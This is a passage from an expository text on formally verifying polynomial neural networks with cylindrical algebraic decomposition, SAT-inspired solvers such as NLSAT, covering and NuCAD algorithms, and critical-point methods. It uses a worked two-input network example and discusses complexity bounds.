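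- a root runs off to infinity, and then the *leading coefficient* (the coefficient of the highest power of $x_2$) is zero;
- a root of one polynomial meets a root of another, and then the *resultant* of the two polynomials is zero.

The resultant is a determinant built from the coefficients of both polynomials. The resultant, the discriminant and the leading coefficient do not contain $x_2$, and together they form the *projection* of the original set. Between neighbouring roots of the projection polynomials, the original polynomials are *delineable*, meaning that their roots in $x_2$ form separate curves that neither cross nor end. One sample value of $x_1$ is therefore enough to determine how the curves are arranged above the whole interval.

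A vanishing leading coefficient is what made the weight $w=5$ an exceptional case in the previous section, where the coefficient of $x_2^2$ was $5-w$.

With more variables, the algorithm projects repeatedly, eliminating $x_n$, then $x_{n-1}$, and so on until only polynomials in $x_1$ remain. It then isolates their real roots, for example with Sturm sequences, and these roots divide the real line into points and open intervals.

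### The running network

For the running network, the only polynomial to project is $B = 3x_2^2 - 2(x_1+1)x_2 - (8x_1^2+6x_1)$. Its leading coefficient in $x_2$ is never zero, and with only one polynomial there are no resultants. That leaves the discriminant from the previous section, $4(25x_1^2+20x_1+1)$, with roots

$$\alpha=\frac{-2-\sqrt3}{5}\approx-0.746 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta=\frac{-2+\sqrt3}{5}\approx-0.054.$$

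They cut the $x_1$-axis into five cells. The next phase, called *lifting*, substitutes a sample value from each cell into $B$ and finds the real roots of the resulting polynomial in $x_2$. At $x_1=-1$, for example, $B=3x_2^2-2$ has two roots, so the stack has five cells. At $x_1=\alpha$, $B$ has one double root, and at $x_1=-\tfrac25$ it has no real roots. The five stacks contain $5+3+1+3+5=17$ cells. England draws a decomposition of the same shape for $x^2+bx+1$.

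The test property also involves the edges of the strip, so its polynomials include $x_1+\tfrac7{10}$ and $x_1+\tfrac1{10}$. These contain no $x_2$ and go straight to the last step, where they add two cut points between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The cut points split the middle column into five, each with a single cell, and the total rises to 21 cells.

| Cell on the $x_1$-axis | Sample $x_1$ | Roots of $B$ in $x_2$ | Signs of $B$, bottom to top |
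|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1<\alpha$ | $-1$ | $\pm\sqrt{2/3}$ | + 0 − 0 + |
| $x_1=\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $(3-\sqrt3)/15$, double | + 0 + |
| $\alpha<x_1<-\tfrac7{10}$ | $-\tfrac{18}{25}$ | none | + |
| $x_1=-\tfrac7{10}$ | $-\tfrac7{10}$ | none | + |
| $-\tfrac7{10}<x_1<-\tfrac1{10}$ | $-\tfrac25$ | none | + |
| $x_1=-\tfrac1{10}$ | $-\tfrac1{10}$ | none | + |
| $-\tfrac1{10}<x_1<\beta$ | $-\tfrac2{25}$ | none | + |
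| $x_1=\beta$ | $\beta$ | $(3+\sqrt3)/15$, double | + 0 + |
| $x_1>\beta$ | $0$ | $0$ and $\tfrac23$ | + 0 − 0 + |

The strip consists of three cells: the vertical line at $-\tfrac7{10}$, the vertical line at $-\tfrac1{10}$, and the region between them. At the sample points, all with $x_2=0$, $B$ equals $0.28$, $0.52$ and $1.12$ respectively. The discriminant guarantees that $B$ keeps one sign on each cell, so these three positive values prove that the test property is true for every input in the strip.

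If the left edge of the strip moves to $-\tfrac34$, just beyond $\alpha$, the stack above that edge has five cells, because $B$ has roots there at $x_2=0$ and $x_2=\tfrac16$. The midpoint of these roots, $\tfrac1{12}$, is a natural sample for the sector between them and gives a counterexample from the sliver that random testing usually misses.

Two of the sample values in the table, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are irrational. They are *real algebraic numbers*, meaning real roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. A program stores $\alpha$ exactly, as the polynomial $25x^2+20x+1$ together with the interval from $-\tfrac34$ to $-\tfrac7{10}$, which contains no other root. Lifting over such a sample means finding the roots of polynomials whose coefficients are algebraic numbers, and exact arithmetic with these numbers is much slower than with fractions.

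### Reading off the truth value

Once every cell of the top level has a truth value, the algorithm removes the quantifiers, starting with the innermost. If the quantifier on $x_n$ is "for all", a stack is true when all its cells are true, and if it is "there exists", one true cell is enough. The cell beneath each stack takes the stack's truth value, and the algorithm repeats the procedure one dimension lower.

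Every stack in the table contains a plus sign, so for every $x_1$ there is some $x_2$ with $B>0$. If $x_1$ is free, the algorithm stops at the $x_1$-line and collects the cells where the formula is true. For the formula $\forall x_2: B(x_1,x_2)>0$, these are the five cells between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Together they give the condition $25x_1^2+20x_1+1<0$ from the previous section.

The same 21 cells are enough to answer any other question about the signs of these three polynomials, as long as it quantifies the variables in the same order. *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is more than a user normally needs. Most improvements to CAD reduce that excess.

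### Why the cost is doubly exponential

Each projection can roughly square two quantities at once: the degree of the polynomials and how many there are.

The resultant of two polynomials of total degree $d$ can have total degree $d^2$. A network with five inputs and two squaring layers has degree 4, so removing four variables can raise the degree from 4 to $4^2$, $4^4$, $4^8$ and finally $4^{16}$. Taking discriminants raises the degree almost as fast, from $d$ to at most $d(d-1)$, so even a single polynomial of degree 4 can lead to one of degree about $3\times10^8$ in the last variable.

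A set of $m$ polynomials has $m(m-1)/2$ pairwise resultants and $m$ discriminants, for a total of $m(m+1)/2$ new polynomials, not counting coefficients. The table starts with ten polynomials of degree 4 in five variables.

| Variables left | Largest possible total degree | Discriminants and resultants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 10 (the input) |
| 4 | 16 | 55 |
| 3 | 256 | 1,540 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 1,186,570 |
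| 1 | 4,294,967,296 | about $7\times10^{11}$ |

After $r$ projections, the degree can be as large as $d^{2^r}$. The exponent itself doubles every time, which is what *doubly exponential* means.

The number of cells follows from these two quantities. Suppose that at some level there are $m_i$ polynomials of degree at most $d_i$. Over one sample point they have at most $m_id_i$ real roots, so the stack has at most $2m_id_i+1$ cells. The whole decomposition therefore has at most $\prod_i(2m_id_i+1)$ cells. England, Bradford and Davenport (2019), in *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition with Equational Constraints*, carry out this calculation with $d$ as the largest degree in any single variable. A projection then raises $d$ to at most $2d^2$, and by grouping the polynomials they can bound the growth in their number by $m^2$ (or $2m^2$ in the first step). The dominant term of their bound is

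$$(2d)^{2^n-1}\,m^{2^n-1}\,2^{2^{n-1}-1}.$$

For a single polynomial of degree 4 in five variables, this is $2^{108}$, or about $3\times10^{32}$. With a sixth variable it becomes $2^{220}$, or about $2\times10^{66}$, so adding one variable roughly doubles the number of digits.

Such bounds can be very pessimistic, because many roots are complex and repeated discriminants and resultants usually factor into polynomials of lower degree. For the running network, the full product allows 165 cells, but there are only 17. But Davenport and Heintz proved in 1988 that some inputs do require doubly exponential output.

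Some of the degree of the projection polynomials comes from apparent intersections that a verifier may not need. Suppose three surfaces in three-dimensional space, $f_1=0$, $f_2=0$ and $f_3=0$, each have degree $d$. Eliminating $z$ projects two curves onto the plane, the one where $f_1$ meets $f_2$ and the one where $f_1$ meets $f_3$. The next resultant finds where these projections cross. All three surfaces meet at some of the crossings, but at others one curve passes above the other. England and Davenport (2016), in *The complexity of cylindrical algebraic decomposition with respect to polynomial degree*, explain that a polynomial of degree $d^3$ would be enough for the true meeting points, whereas the repeated resultant has degree of order $d^4$. A full CAD may still need the false crossings, because the vertical order of the curves can change there.

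### Smaller projections

Collins's original projection set contained subresultant coefficients as well as the discriminants, resultants and leading coefficients listed above. Subresultant coefficients are further determinants that show how many roots two polynomials share. Scott McCallum later proved that discriminants, resultants and coefficients are enough, provided that a certain degenerate case does not arise. In 1994 Daniel Lazard proposed a still smaller set, which drops all the coefficients of each polynomial except the first and last.

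In the running network, the choice of coefficients can greatly affect the number of cells. With all three coefficients of $B$, McCallum's set would add cuts at $x_1=-1$, $-\tfrac34$ and $0$, increasing the number of cells from 17 to 47. Lazard's set omits the middle coefficient, which removes the cut at $-1$ and gives 37 cells. None of these cuts is needed here, because the number of real roots of $B$ does not change at those values. England and colleagues note that, with McCallum's operator, a program can safely discard the other coefficients when the leading one is a nonzero constant. Doing so here brings the number of cells back to 17.

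*Nullification* is the degenerate case in which a polynomial vanishes identically above a cell. McCallum, Parusiński and Paunescu (2016), in *Validity proof of Lazard's method for CAD construction*, use the example $yz-x$, which a bilinear layer with biases can easily produce. Above the point $x=y=0$, this polynomial is zero for every $z$, so it has no isolated roots from which to build a stack. In every neighbourhood of this point, the surface $z=x/y$ reaches every height. McCallum's theorem does not apply above such a cell. A program that uses his projection must check for nullification during lifting and, if it occurs, may have to start again with a larger projection set.

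Lazard's method changes the substitution step instead. For $yz-x$, it first sets $x=0$, which leaves $yz$. Setting $y=0$ would then make the polynomial zero, so the method first divides by $y$, leaving $z$. It then splits the stack at the root $z=0$, which is the surface's height along the line $x=0$ for every nonzero $y$. Other researchers found a gap in Lazard's proof, and for about two decades it was unclear whether his method was always correct. McCallum and colleagues supplied a complete proof, which holds for every finite set of polynomials. For network verification, the main benefit is that a nullified polynomial no longer forces a restart.

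### Using equations between hidden units

If a formula can be true only where $f=0$, the projection can leave out most resultants that do not involve $f$, because the signs of the other polynomials do not matter where $f \neq 0$. England and colleagues call such an equation an *equational constraint* and show how to use one in each of several successive projections. In their worked example, with six polynomials in five variables, the number of cells falls from 1,118,205 to between 93 and 113, depending on which equations the program uses at each step.

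When each hidden unit of a network has its own variable, each of these variables comes with an equation. According to England and colleagues, every suitable equation lowers the double exponent by one. A smaller projection achieves this for the number of polynomials. To control the degree as well, they first replace the equations with a Gröbner basis, an equivalent system from which variables are easier to eliminate. Adding variables for the hidden units therefore need not raise the double exponent, but it doesn't lower it either, because eliminating those variables brings back the full degree.

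### Stopping early and skipping thin cells

*Partial CAD* avoids lifting where the answer is already known. In the test property, the implication holds for every $x_2$ when $x_1$ is outside the strip. Six of the nine cells on the $x_1$-axis lie outside, so only the other three need a stack, and the algorithm builds three cells of the plane instead of 21. It can also stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but if the property is true, it must check every cell in the region.

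*Open CAD* keeps only the cells of full dimension, which in the plane means regions but not curves or points. Seven of the 17 cells for the running network remain. A region always contains rational points, so every sample point can be rational. *Cylindrical Algebraic Sub-Decompositions* (2014) reports that avoiding algebraic numbers also lowers the exponents in the running-time bound. Lee and colleagues implemented only this version because their computer algebra system cannot yet store irrational roots exactly.

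The restriction is harmless if the counterexamples satisfy strict inequalities. Take the claim that an output never exceeds $M$ on a box. If $f(x)>M$ at one point of the box, then by continuity $f>M$ on a small region inside the box, so an open CAD will have a sample point that violates the claim. The same argument works for monotonicity, but it fails for classification if a tie counts as a violation. If the strip began exactly at $\alpha$, the scores would tie at a single point, where the line $x_1=\alpha$ touches the decision boundary. An open CAD would not include that point, so it could establish only that class $c$ never scores strictly less than $c'$ in the strip.

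### The order of the variables

Both variables in the test property are under "for all", so the algorithm may eliminate $x_1$ first instead of $x_2$. As a polynomial in $x_1$, $B$ has leading coefficient $-8$ and discriminant $4(25x_2^2-10x_2+9)$, which is positive for every $x_2$. Every horizontal line therefore crosses the decision boundary exactly twice, and the $x_2$-axis needs no cuts. The decomposition then has a single stack of five cells, compared with 17 cells earlier.

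Including the edges of the strip adds the resultants of $B$ with $x_1+\tfrac7{10}$ and $x_1+\tfrac1{10}$, which are $B(-\tfrac7{10},x_2)$ and $B(-\tfrac1{10},x_2)$ up to a constant factor. Neither has a real root, so there is still only one stack. It has nine cells instead of 21, and all the samples can be rational because the boundary meets the line $x_2=0$ at $x_1=-\tfrac34$ and $x_1=0$, one on each side of the strip.

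The difference between elimination orders can be far larger. Lee and colleagues give a polynomial of degree 5 in $x$ and degree 1 in $y$ for which one order produces 57 cells and the other only three. Eliminating $y$ first is better here because the equation has exactly one solution for $y$ at every $x$. Their program generalises this idea with a rule called *gmods*, which eliminates the variable with the lowest total degree across the polynomials. Brown's heuristic, another widely used rule, also uses statistics that are quick to compute. Five inputs have 120 possible orders and ten have 3,628,800, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. If each polynomial involves only a few variables, an order based on which variables occur together can preserve some of that sparsity.

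The choice of variable order affects how much computation is needed but not the answer, so it is safe to leave to machine learning. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) traces the idea to a 2014 experiment by Huang and colleagues. They trained a classifier on 7,001 problems in three variables to pick one of three human-designed rules for each problem, and the classifier did better than any single rule used throughout. Later models chose the order directly or predicted the running time of each order.

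Some of this early success was misleading. Two groups reported in 2023 that one of the six variable orders was the best far more often than the others in the standard collection of three-variable problems. The models had partly learned to pick that order, and their performance dropped on a balanced test set. Renaming the variables in each problem removes the bias and creates extra training data. Models trained on the enlarged collection recovered most of the lost performance. The original collection also contained many near-duplicates. When one group discarded problems whose cell counts matched another problem's for all six orders, only a sixth of the data remained.

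More recent systems use reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the number of cells, or transformers pre-trained on algebraic tasks that take less computation. The reinforcement learning system can handle problems with different numbers of variables. It clearly beat other methods on random polynomials, but its lead was smaller on problems from applications. Perhaps the most useful product so far is a rule of a few lines that uses no machine learning itself. Pickering and colleagues built it from the three features that mattered most to their trained models, and a separate group later found that it also performed well on new data. None of the experiments that Shafiq and colleagues describe concerns neural networks, so it's unclear which of these methods would be best for polynomials that come from squaring or bilinear layers.

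### Solvers that build only the cells they need

Michel, Mathonet and Zénaïdi (2026), in *Further results on Minimal and Minimum Cylindrical Algebraic Decompositions*, study how coarse a CAD can be while still describing a given set. They prove that a set in the plane has a unique coarsest CAD for each order of the variables. For the region where class $c$ wins in the running network, this is the CAD with 17 cells. In three or more dimensions, some sets have several minimal CADs and no single coarsest one.

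If a property is true, its counterexample set is empty, and the coarsest CAD of an empty set is a single cell, the whole space. To prove the property, a solver only has to show that every point violates at least one of the conditions for a counterexample, which doesn't require determining the sign of every polynomial everywhere. Several modern algorithms exploit this by testing a point first and using projection only to explain why the point is not a counterexample.

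They are inspired by SAT solvers, which decide whether a formula made of "and", "or" and "not" can be true. A SAT solver assigns values step by step until it reaches a contradiction, then identifies the assignments that caused it and records a rule (a *clause*) that excludes that combination in future. The main difference is that a real variable has infinitely many possible values, so excluding them one at a time would never end.

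NLSAT, which Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2012, solves this problem with cells. To verify the test property, it would look for a point with $-\tfrac7{10}\le x_1\le-\tfrac1{10}$ and $B\le0$. Suppose it tries $x_1=-\tfrac25$. Then $B=3x_2^2-\tfrac65x_2+\tfrac{28}{25}$, which is always positive because its discriminant is negative, so no $x_2$ completes the counterexample. The discriminant stays negative for every $x_1$ between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so NLSAT adds a clause that excludes this entire interval whenever $B\le0$ is required. Since the interval contains $[-\tfrac7{10},-\tfrac1{10}]$, no candidates remain, and the property is proved after one trial value.

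If the strip extends to $-\tfrac34$, the same clause leaves only the values from $-\tfrac34$ to $\alpha$. Each of these values has some $x_2$ for which $B\le0$, so the second trial value must lead to a counterexample. Random testing has no comparable way to use failed trials to narrow the search.

Ábrahám and colleagues proposed *cylindrical algebraic coverings*, which keep more of the structure of a CAD but allow cells to overlap. For the test property, the algorithm starts with the two intervals that the strip excludes, $x_1<-\tfrac7{10}$ and $x_1>-\tfrac1{10}$. It picks a value outside both, say $-\tfrac25$ again, and finds that $B>0$ for every $x_2$. The discriminant shows that the same holds for every $x_1$ between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The three intervals together cover the whole line, which proves the property.

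The algorithm extends a partial sample one coordinate at a time. When excluded intervals cover every possible value of the next coordinate, it computes how far the earlier coordinates can move before a gap opens. This computation uses discriminants, resultants and leading coefficients, but only for the polynomials that bound the intervals used in the cover, whereas a full CAD would project all the polynomials.

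NLSAT and coverings differ mainly in how they store what they have excluded. NLSAT keeps its clauses for the rest of the search, so it can reuse them elsewhere, but having many of them slows it down. The covering algorithm keeps excluded cells only along the current branch and returns a short list of conflicting constraints at the end. According to Nalbach and Ábrahám, the covering implementation in the solver cvc5 outperforms the NLSAT implementations in the solvers z3 and yices2.

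Christopher Brown's *non-uniform CAD* (NuCAD) uses disjoint cells again, but no longer requires them to line up in columns across the whole space. It chooses a sample point, builds a cell around it on which the truth of the formula is constant, splits the remaining space into pieces, and repeats this in each piece. Starting from $(-\tfrac25,0)$ in the test property, it would exclude the column between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then the remaining two half-planes on either side and the vertical lines at $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for a total of five cells, compared with three in the covering.

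Brown's version of NuCAD handled only open cells, so it could miss violations on a boundary. The 2025 variant by Nalbach and Ábrahám includes cells of every dimension, which makes it complete. It also handles alternating quantifiers during the search, by treating each block of identical quantifiers as a unit. They compared it with coverings on 12,154 quantifier-free formulas, asking for a description of all solutions. With a one-minute limit per formula, coverings solved 9,559 and NuCAD solved 9,253. On the formulas that both solved, NuCAD explored about 30 times as many sections, where sample points are often irrational. Coverings also worked better on formulas of high degree. The formulas that only coverings solved had an average maximum degree of 9.85, against 3.8 for those that only NuCAD solved. This suggests that coverings are the better starting point for deep polynomial networks,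 although the benchmark was not designed to test such networks.

NLSAT, coverings and NuCAD still eliminate one variable at a time, so in the worst case they can run into the same doubly exponential growth in degree. In principle, ordinary verification can avoid this, because it only requires deciding whether a counterexample exists. There are algorithms that do this in time singly exponential in the number of variables, but Ábrahám and colleagues reported in 2020 that no implementation achieved that bound in general.

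## Critical-point methods

To verify a property, we only need to know whether its counterexample set is empty. Testing a finite list of points settles this if the list includes at least one point from every connected piece the set might have. Critical-point methods find such a list without decomposing the space. On a closed and bounded piece, a continuous function has a smallest value, and the function is stationary where it takes that value. For polynomials, the stationary points are the solutions of a system of polynomial equations, and there are usually finitely many. The algorithm solves the system and tests the formula at each solution. It doesn't eliminate variables one at a time, so it avoids the repeated squaring of degrees that makes CAD slow.

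### Minimising a polynomial over a box

Suppose a network's output $f$ has degree $d$ in $n$ inputs, and the property is that $f>0$ on a box. This is true exactly when the minimum of $f$ over the box is positive. The box has $3^n$ faces, counting its interior, sides, edges and corners, because on each face every coordinate is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or free. If the minimum is on a face with $k$ free coordinates, and not on a smaller face, the partial derivatives of $f$ in those $k$ coordinates are zero there.

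This gives $k$ equations of degree at most $d-1$. By the Bézout bound, which is the product of the degrees, they have at most $(d-1)^k$ isolated complex solutions. There are $\binom{n}{k}2^{n-k}$ faces with $k$ free coordinates, so the total number of isolated critical points is at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}2^{n-k}(d-1)^k=(d+1)^n.$$

A network with two squaring layers has $d=4$, which gives 625 critical points for four inputs and 390,625 for eight.

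For the running network on the part of the test strip where $-1\le x_2\le 1$, we have $d=2$ and $n=2$, so there are at most nine critical points.

| Face | Critical point | $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | $(-\tfrac25,\tfrac15)$ | 1 |
| $x_1=-\tfrac7{10}$ | $(-\tfrac7{10},\tfrac1{10})$ | 0.25 |
| $x_1=-\tfrac1{10}$ | $(-\tfrac1{10},\tfrac3{10})$ | 0.25 |
| $x_2=-1$ | $(-\tfrac14,-1)$ | 5.5 |
| $x_2=1$ | $(-\tfrac12,1)$ | 3 |
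| Corners with $x_1=-\tfrac7{10}$ | $x_2=-1$ and $x_2=1$ | 3.88 and 2.68 |
| Corners with $x_1=-\tfrac1{10}$ | $x_2=-1$ and $x_2=1$ | 5.32 and 1.72 |

The smallest value is $0.25$, so class $c$ wins everywhere in the box. Quantifier elimination gave the same margin for the whole strip. In general, some solutions are complex or lie outside their face, and the algorithm discards them.

The bound $(d+1)^n$ cannot be improved in general. Two squaring layers can compute the degree-4 polynomial $\sum_i x_i^2(x_i-1)^2$, because $x(x-1)=(x-\tfrac12)^2-\tfrac14$. If every input ranges from $-1$ to $2$, each coordinate of a critical point can independently be $-1$, $0$, $\tfrac12$, $1$ or $2$. This gives $5^n$ critical points, all real and in the box.

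The count includes only isolated critical points. To be sure the minimum is attained at one of them, we have to assume that each of the $3^n$ systems has finitely many complex solutions. Almost all polynomials of degree $d$ satisfy this assumption. It holds, for example, if on every face the derivatives of the degree-$d$ part of $f$ have no common zero other than the origin.

Real networks can easily violate this assumption. If the first layer has fewer units than there are inputs, moving the input in certain directions changes none of the units, so every interior critical point lies on a line of critical points. When the domain is a box, we can start from a minimum and move along such a line without changing $f$ until we reach a lower-dimensional face. If the first layer has $h$ units, we can repeat this until at most $h$ coordinates are free. The minimum value therefore also occurs on a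 face with at most $h$ free coordinates, and we can ignore the larger faces.

The method extends to a bounded region described by inequalities $g_1\ge0,\dots,g_s\ge0$. Some of the $g_i$ may be zero at a minimum point, and the surface where they are all zero replaces the face. The algorithm solves one system for each set of $g_i$ that can be zero at the same point. If the surfaces $g_i=0$ are in general position, at most $n$ of them meet at any point.

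### Where the simple version fails

On an unbounded region, a polynomial may approach a value without ever reaching it. Berthomieu, Ferguson and Safey El Din (2021), in *On the computation of asymptotic critical values of polynomial maps and applications*, give the example

$$f=x_1^4+(x_1x_2-1)^2,$$

which a network with two squaring layers can compute. Its only critical point is $(0,0)$, where $f=1$. But at $x_1=1/t$ and $x_2=t$, it equals $1/t^4$, which tends to zero as $t$ grows. Someone who checked only the critical points would wrongly conclude that $f>\tfrac12$ everywhere. The paper therefore gives an algorithm for also finding such limits, which it calls asymptotic critical values. A single polynomial has at most $(d-1)^{n-1}(d+1)$ of them.

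Singular surfaces are another difficulty. A point on the surface $f=0$ is *singular* if every partial derivative of $f$ is zero there. The running network's decision boundary has no singular points, because the partial derivatives of $B$ are both zero only at $(-\tfrac25,\tfrac15)$, where $B=1$. If the two output biases were equal, $B$ would be $u_1-u_2$, and the boundary would be two lines that cross at that point.

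Singular points satisfy the critical-point equations automatically, so if they form a curve, the system has infinitely many solutions. This often happens when an algorithm replaces several equations $f_1=\dots=f_p=0$ with the single equation $f_1^2+\dots+f_p^2=0$, which has the same real solutions but makes them all singular.

An unsuitable function can have infinitely many critical points even on a smooth surface. For example, the height of a ring lying flat on a table is greatest along an entire circle. Tilting the ring leaves only four critical points.

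### Infinitesimal deformations

One remedy is to change the polynomial slightly and then let the change shrink to zero. The polynomial $(x_1+2x_2)^2$ takes its minimum value, zero, along a whole line. If we add $\zeta\left((x_1-1)^2+x_2^2\right)$ for some $\zeta>0$, the only critical point is

$$\left(\frac{4+\zeta}{5+\zeta},\ \frac{-2}{5+\zeta}\right).$$

As $\zeta$ tends to zero, this point tends to $(\tfrac45,-\tfrac25)$, which is on the original line.

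A fixed value of $\zeta$, such as $10^{-9}$, would be too large for some polynomials, so the general algorithm treats $\zeta$ as an *infinitesimal*, a positive quantity smaller than every positive rational number. As Basu explains, the algorithm then computes with Puiseux series, which are power series in $\zeta$ that may contain fractional powers. These series are ordered and satisfy the same theorems about polynomial inequalities as the real numbers. At the end, the algorithm sets $\zeta$ to zero to obtain ordinary points.

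Unbounded sets need a second infinitesimal, $\varepsilon$. The algorithm adds one variable and intersects the set with a sphere of radius $1/\varepsilon$, which is large enough to reach every piece. To deal with singular points on a bounded surface $Q=0$ of degree $d$, it replaces $Q$ with

$$(1-\zeta)\,Q+\zeta\,G,$$

where $G$ contains the power $x_i^{\bar d}$ of every variable, and $\bar d$ is an even number greater than $d$. Differentiating with respect to $x_i$ gives an equation whose leading term is a multiple of $x_i^{\bar d-1}$. This guarantees finitely many critical points, whatever $Q$ is.

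Basu illustrates this with the surface $x_2^2-x_1^2+x_1^4+x_2^4+x_3^4=0$, which is a single piece with a singular point at the origin. The deformed surface is smooth but has three pieces. The limits of its critical points still include a point on every piece of the original surface.

### Random coordinates and polar varieties

The alternative is to keep the polynomial and choose random coordinates. The running example shows how the choice matters. On the decision boundary $B=0$, the coordinate $x_1$ has one critical point on each branch of the hyperbola, at the values $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the previous section. The coordinate $x_2$ has none, but it takes every real value on each branch, so any horizontal line meets both branches.

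We can use this alternative on any smooth surface if we choose a suitable coordinate. On each piece, the coordinate must either have a critical point or take every real value. In the first case, we look for the critical point. In the second, we fix the coordinate at any value, and the resulting slice meets the piece. Some coordinates meet neither condition. On the hyperbola $xy=1$, the coordinate $x$ has no critical points and never equals zero, so the slice $x=0$ misses both branches. A random linear change of coordinates almost always avoids this problem. For example, $x+y$ has a critical point on each branch, at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and $x-y$ takes every real value on each branch.

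In more dimensions, the algorithm repeats the argument inside each slice. The sets it uses are called *polar varieties*. The $i$-th polar variety consists of the critical points of the projection onto the first $i$ coordinates. For a single polynomial, its equations are

$$f=0,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i+1}}=\dots=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}=0.$$

*Polar Varieties and Efficient Real Elimination* proves that if a set is smooth and bounded, its polar varieties meet every connected component, and the smallest polar variety is finite. *On the geometry of polar varieties* (2009) reports experiments with random coordinates in which the polar varieties of a single polynomial were always smooth, but those of several equations sometimes had singular points. *Smooth Points on Semi-algebraic Sets* (2020) notes that critical-point methods guarantee a real point on each component, but that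 the point may not be smooth. Deciding whether a set is empty does not require a smooth point.

Polar varieties also work for systems of equations, so we can give each hidden unit its own variable. In *Refined bit complexity for the computation of at least one point per connected component*, Elliott, Giesbrecht and colleagues (2026) introduce a Lagrange multiplier for each of $p$ equations in $n$ variables. Each system they solve has at most $2^p\binom{n-1}{p-1}$ solutions if all $p$ equations are quadratic.

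Consider a network with eight inputs and two squaring layers, with $h$ units in the first layer. If each first-layer unit has its own variable, the surface where the output equals a threshold is defined by $h+1$ quadratic equations in $8+h$ variables. The bound is then 288 for $h=2$, 1,920 for $h=3$, 10,560 for $h=4$ and 3,294,720 for $h=8$. If we expand the output into one polynomial of degree 4, the bound is $4\cdot3^7=8{,}748$ for any $h$. Separate variables therefore give the smaller bound only when the first layer has at most three units.

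### From exponent $n^2$ to exponent $O(n)$

At the 1986 International Congress of Mathematicians, Grigor'ev (1986), in *Computational Complexity in Polynomial Algebra*, reported new algorithms for polynomial inequalities that were considerably faster than earlier ones. The full account followed in Grigor'ev and Vorobjov (1988), in *Solving systems of polynomial inequalities in subexponential time*. For $k$ inequalities of degree less than $d$ in $n$ variables, with coefficients of at most $M$ bits, the running time is polynomial in

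$$M(kd)^{n^2}.$$

The algorithm reduces the general problem to finding real roots of a single polynomial. In the companion paper *Solving systems of polynomial inequalities over real closed fields in subexponential time*, Vorobjov and Grigor'ev (1988) allow coefficients that contain infinitesimals. Without infinitesimals, they describe each solution by a polynomial in one variable and a rational interval that contains exactly one of its roots. The degree of this polynomial is at most polynomial in $(kd)^n$.

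Also in 1988, John Canny proved that an algorithm can decide whether such a system has a real solution using an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input. James Renegar then reduced the exponent from $n^2$ to $O(n)$, with a bound of $(sd)^{O(n)}$ operations for $s$ polynomials, which he published in 1992. Saugata Basu, Richard Pollack and Marie-Françoise Roy separated the effects of $s$ and $d$ in 1996, and their bound is

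$$s^{n+1}d^{O(n)}.$$

If the points must also satisfy equations whose solution set has dimension $n'$, the exponent of $s$ falls to $n'+1$, as Basu reports.

The doubly exponential lower bound of Davenport and Heintz relies on formulas that alternate between "for all" and "there exists" many times, with the number of alternations growing with the number of variables. Checking whether a counterexample exists involves only one kind of quantifier, so the bounds above are consistent with that result. For mixed quantifiers, critical-point methods can eliminate a whole block of consecutive quantifiers of the same kind at once, but each additional block multiplies the exponent by roughly its number of variables.

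No method that finds a point on every piece can avoid exponential growth altogether. Basu (2007), in *Algorithmic Semi-algebraic Geometry and Topology*, points out that for small $\varepsilon$ the set where

$$\sum_i x_i^2(x_i-1)^2<\varepsilon$$

has $2^n$ pieces, one around each point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. With 20 inputs, this means more than a million sample points. To prove that there are no counterexamples, a verifier has to rule out every piece that the equations allow.

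The general $d^{O(n)}$ algorithm is nevertheless too slow to use in practice. The exponent $O(n)$ includes an unspecified constant factor, and if that factor were 5, five inputs and degree 4 would require $4^{25}$ operations, or about $10^{15}$. Part of the slowdown comes from the deformation. The general algorithm first squares the polynomials, which raises the degree from 4 to 8, and then needs a larger even degree, 10. In five variables, the deformed system can have $10\cdot9^4=65{,}610$ solutions, whereas the critical-point equations of the original polynomial have at most $4\cdot3^4=324$. If running time grows as the cube of the number of solutions, the deformed system takes about eight million times as long to solve.

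In this approach, every coefficient contains infinitesimals, so each operation on numbers becomes an operation on polynomials. Basu says that even a few infinitesimals require a lot of computation and that taking the limits can be cumbersome. But this is still the only approach that achieves the best known worst-case bounds without random choices.

### The 2026 algorithm

*Computing points in connected components defined by a real inequation* (Berthomieu, Gillot and Safey El Din, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a point in every connected component of the set where a given polynomial $f$ is nonzero. It uses random coordinates and no infinitesimals. Since $f$ has constant sign on each component, its signs at the sample points show whether it is ever negative. The algorithm assumes that the surface $f=0$ is smooth, including at its complex points.

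1. Choose a random linear change of coordinates and random integers $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{n-1}$. From now on, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the new coordinates.
2. For each $k$ from 1 to $n$, fix $x_1=\sigma_1,\dots,x_{k-1}=\sigma_{k-1}$ and solve
$$f=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{k+1}}=\dots=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}=0.$$
The solutions are the critical points of $x_k$ on that slice of the surface.
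3. From each real solution, move a distance $\lambda$ off the surface in both directions along the $x_k$ axis. Choose $\lambda$ small enough that neither move reaches the surface again.
4. Replace each of these points with a nearby rational point. To make this safe, first calculate a distance within which $f$ cannot become zero.
5. Add the point $(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{n-1},0)$ to the list, and convert all the points to the original coordinates.

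The algorithm reaches every piece. If $x_1$ does not take every real value on a piece, the boundary of the piece contains a critical point of $x_1$, which the algorithm finds when $k=1$. Because the surface is smooth, only one piece lies on each side of the surface near that point, so step 3 enters both. If $x_1$ does take every real value, the piece meets the slice $x_1=\sigma_1$, and the same argument applies to $x_2$ within the slice. A piece not reached in any of the $n$ rounds must contain the point added in step 5.

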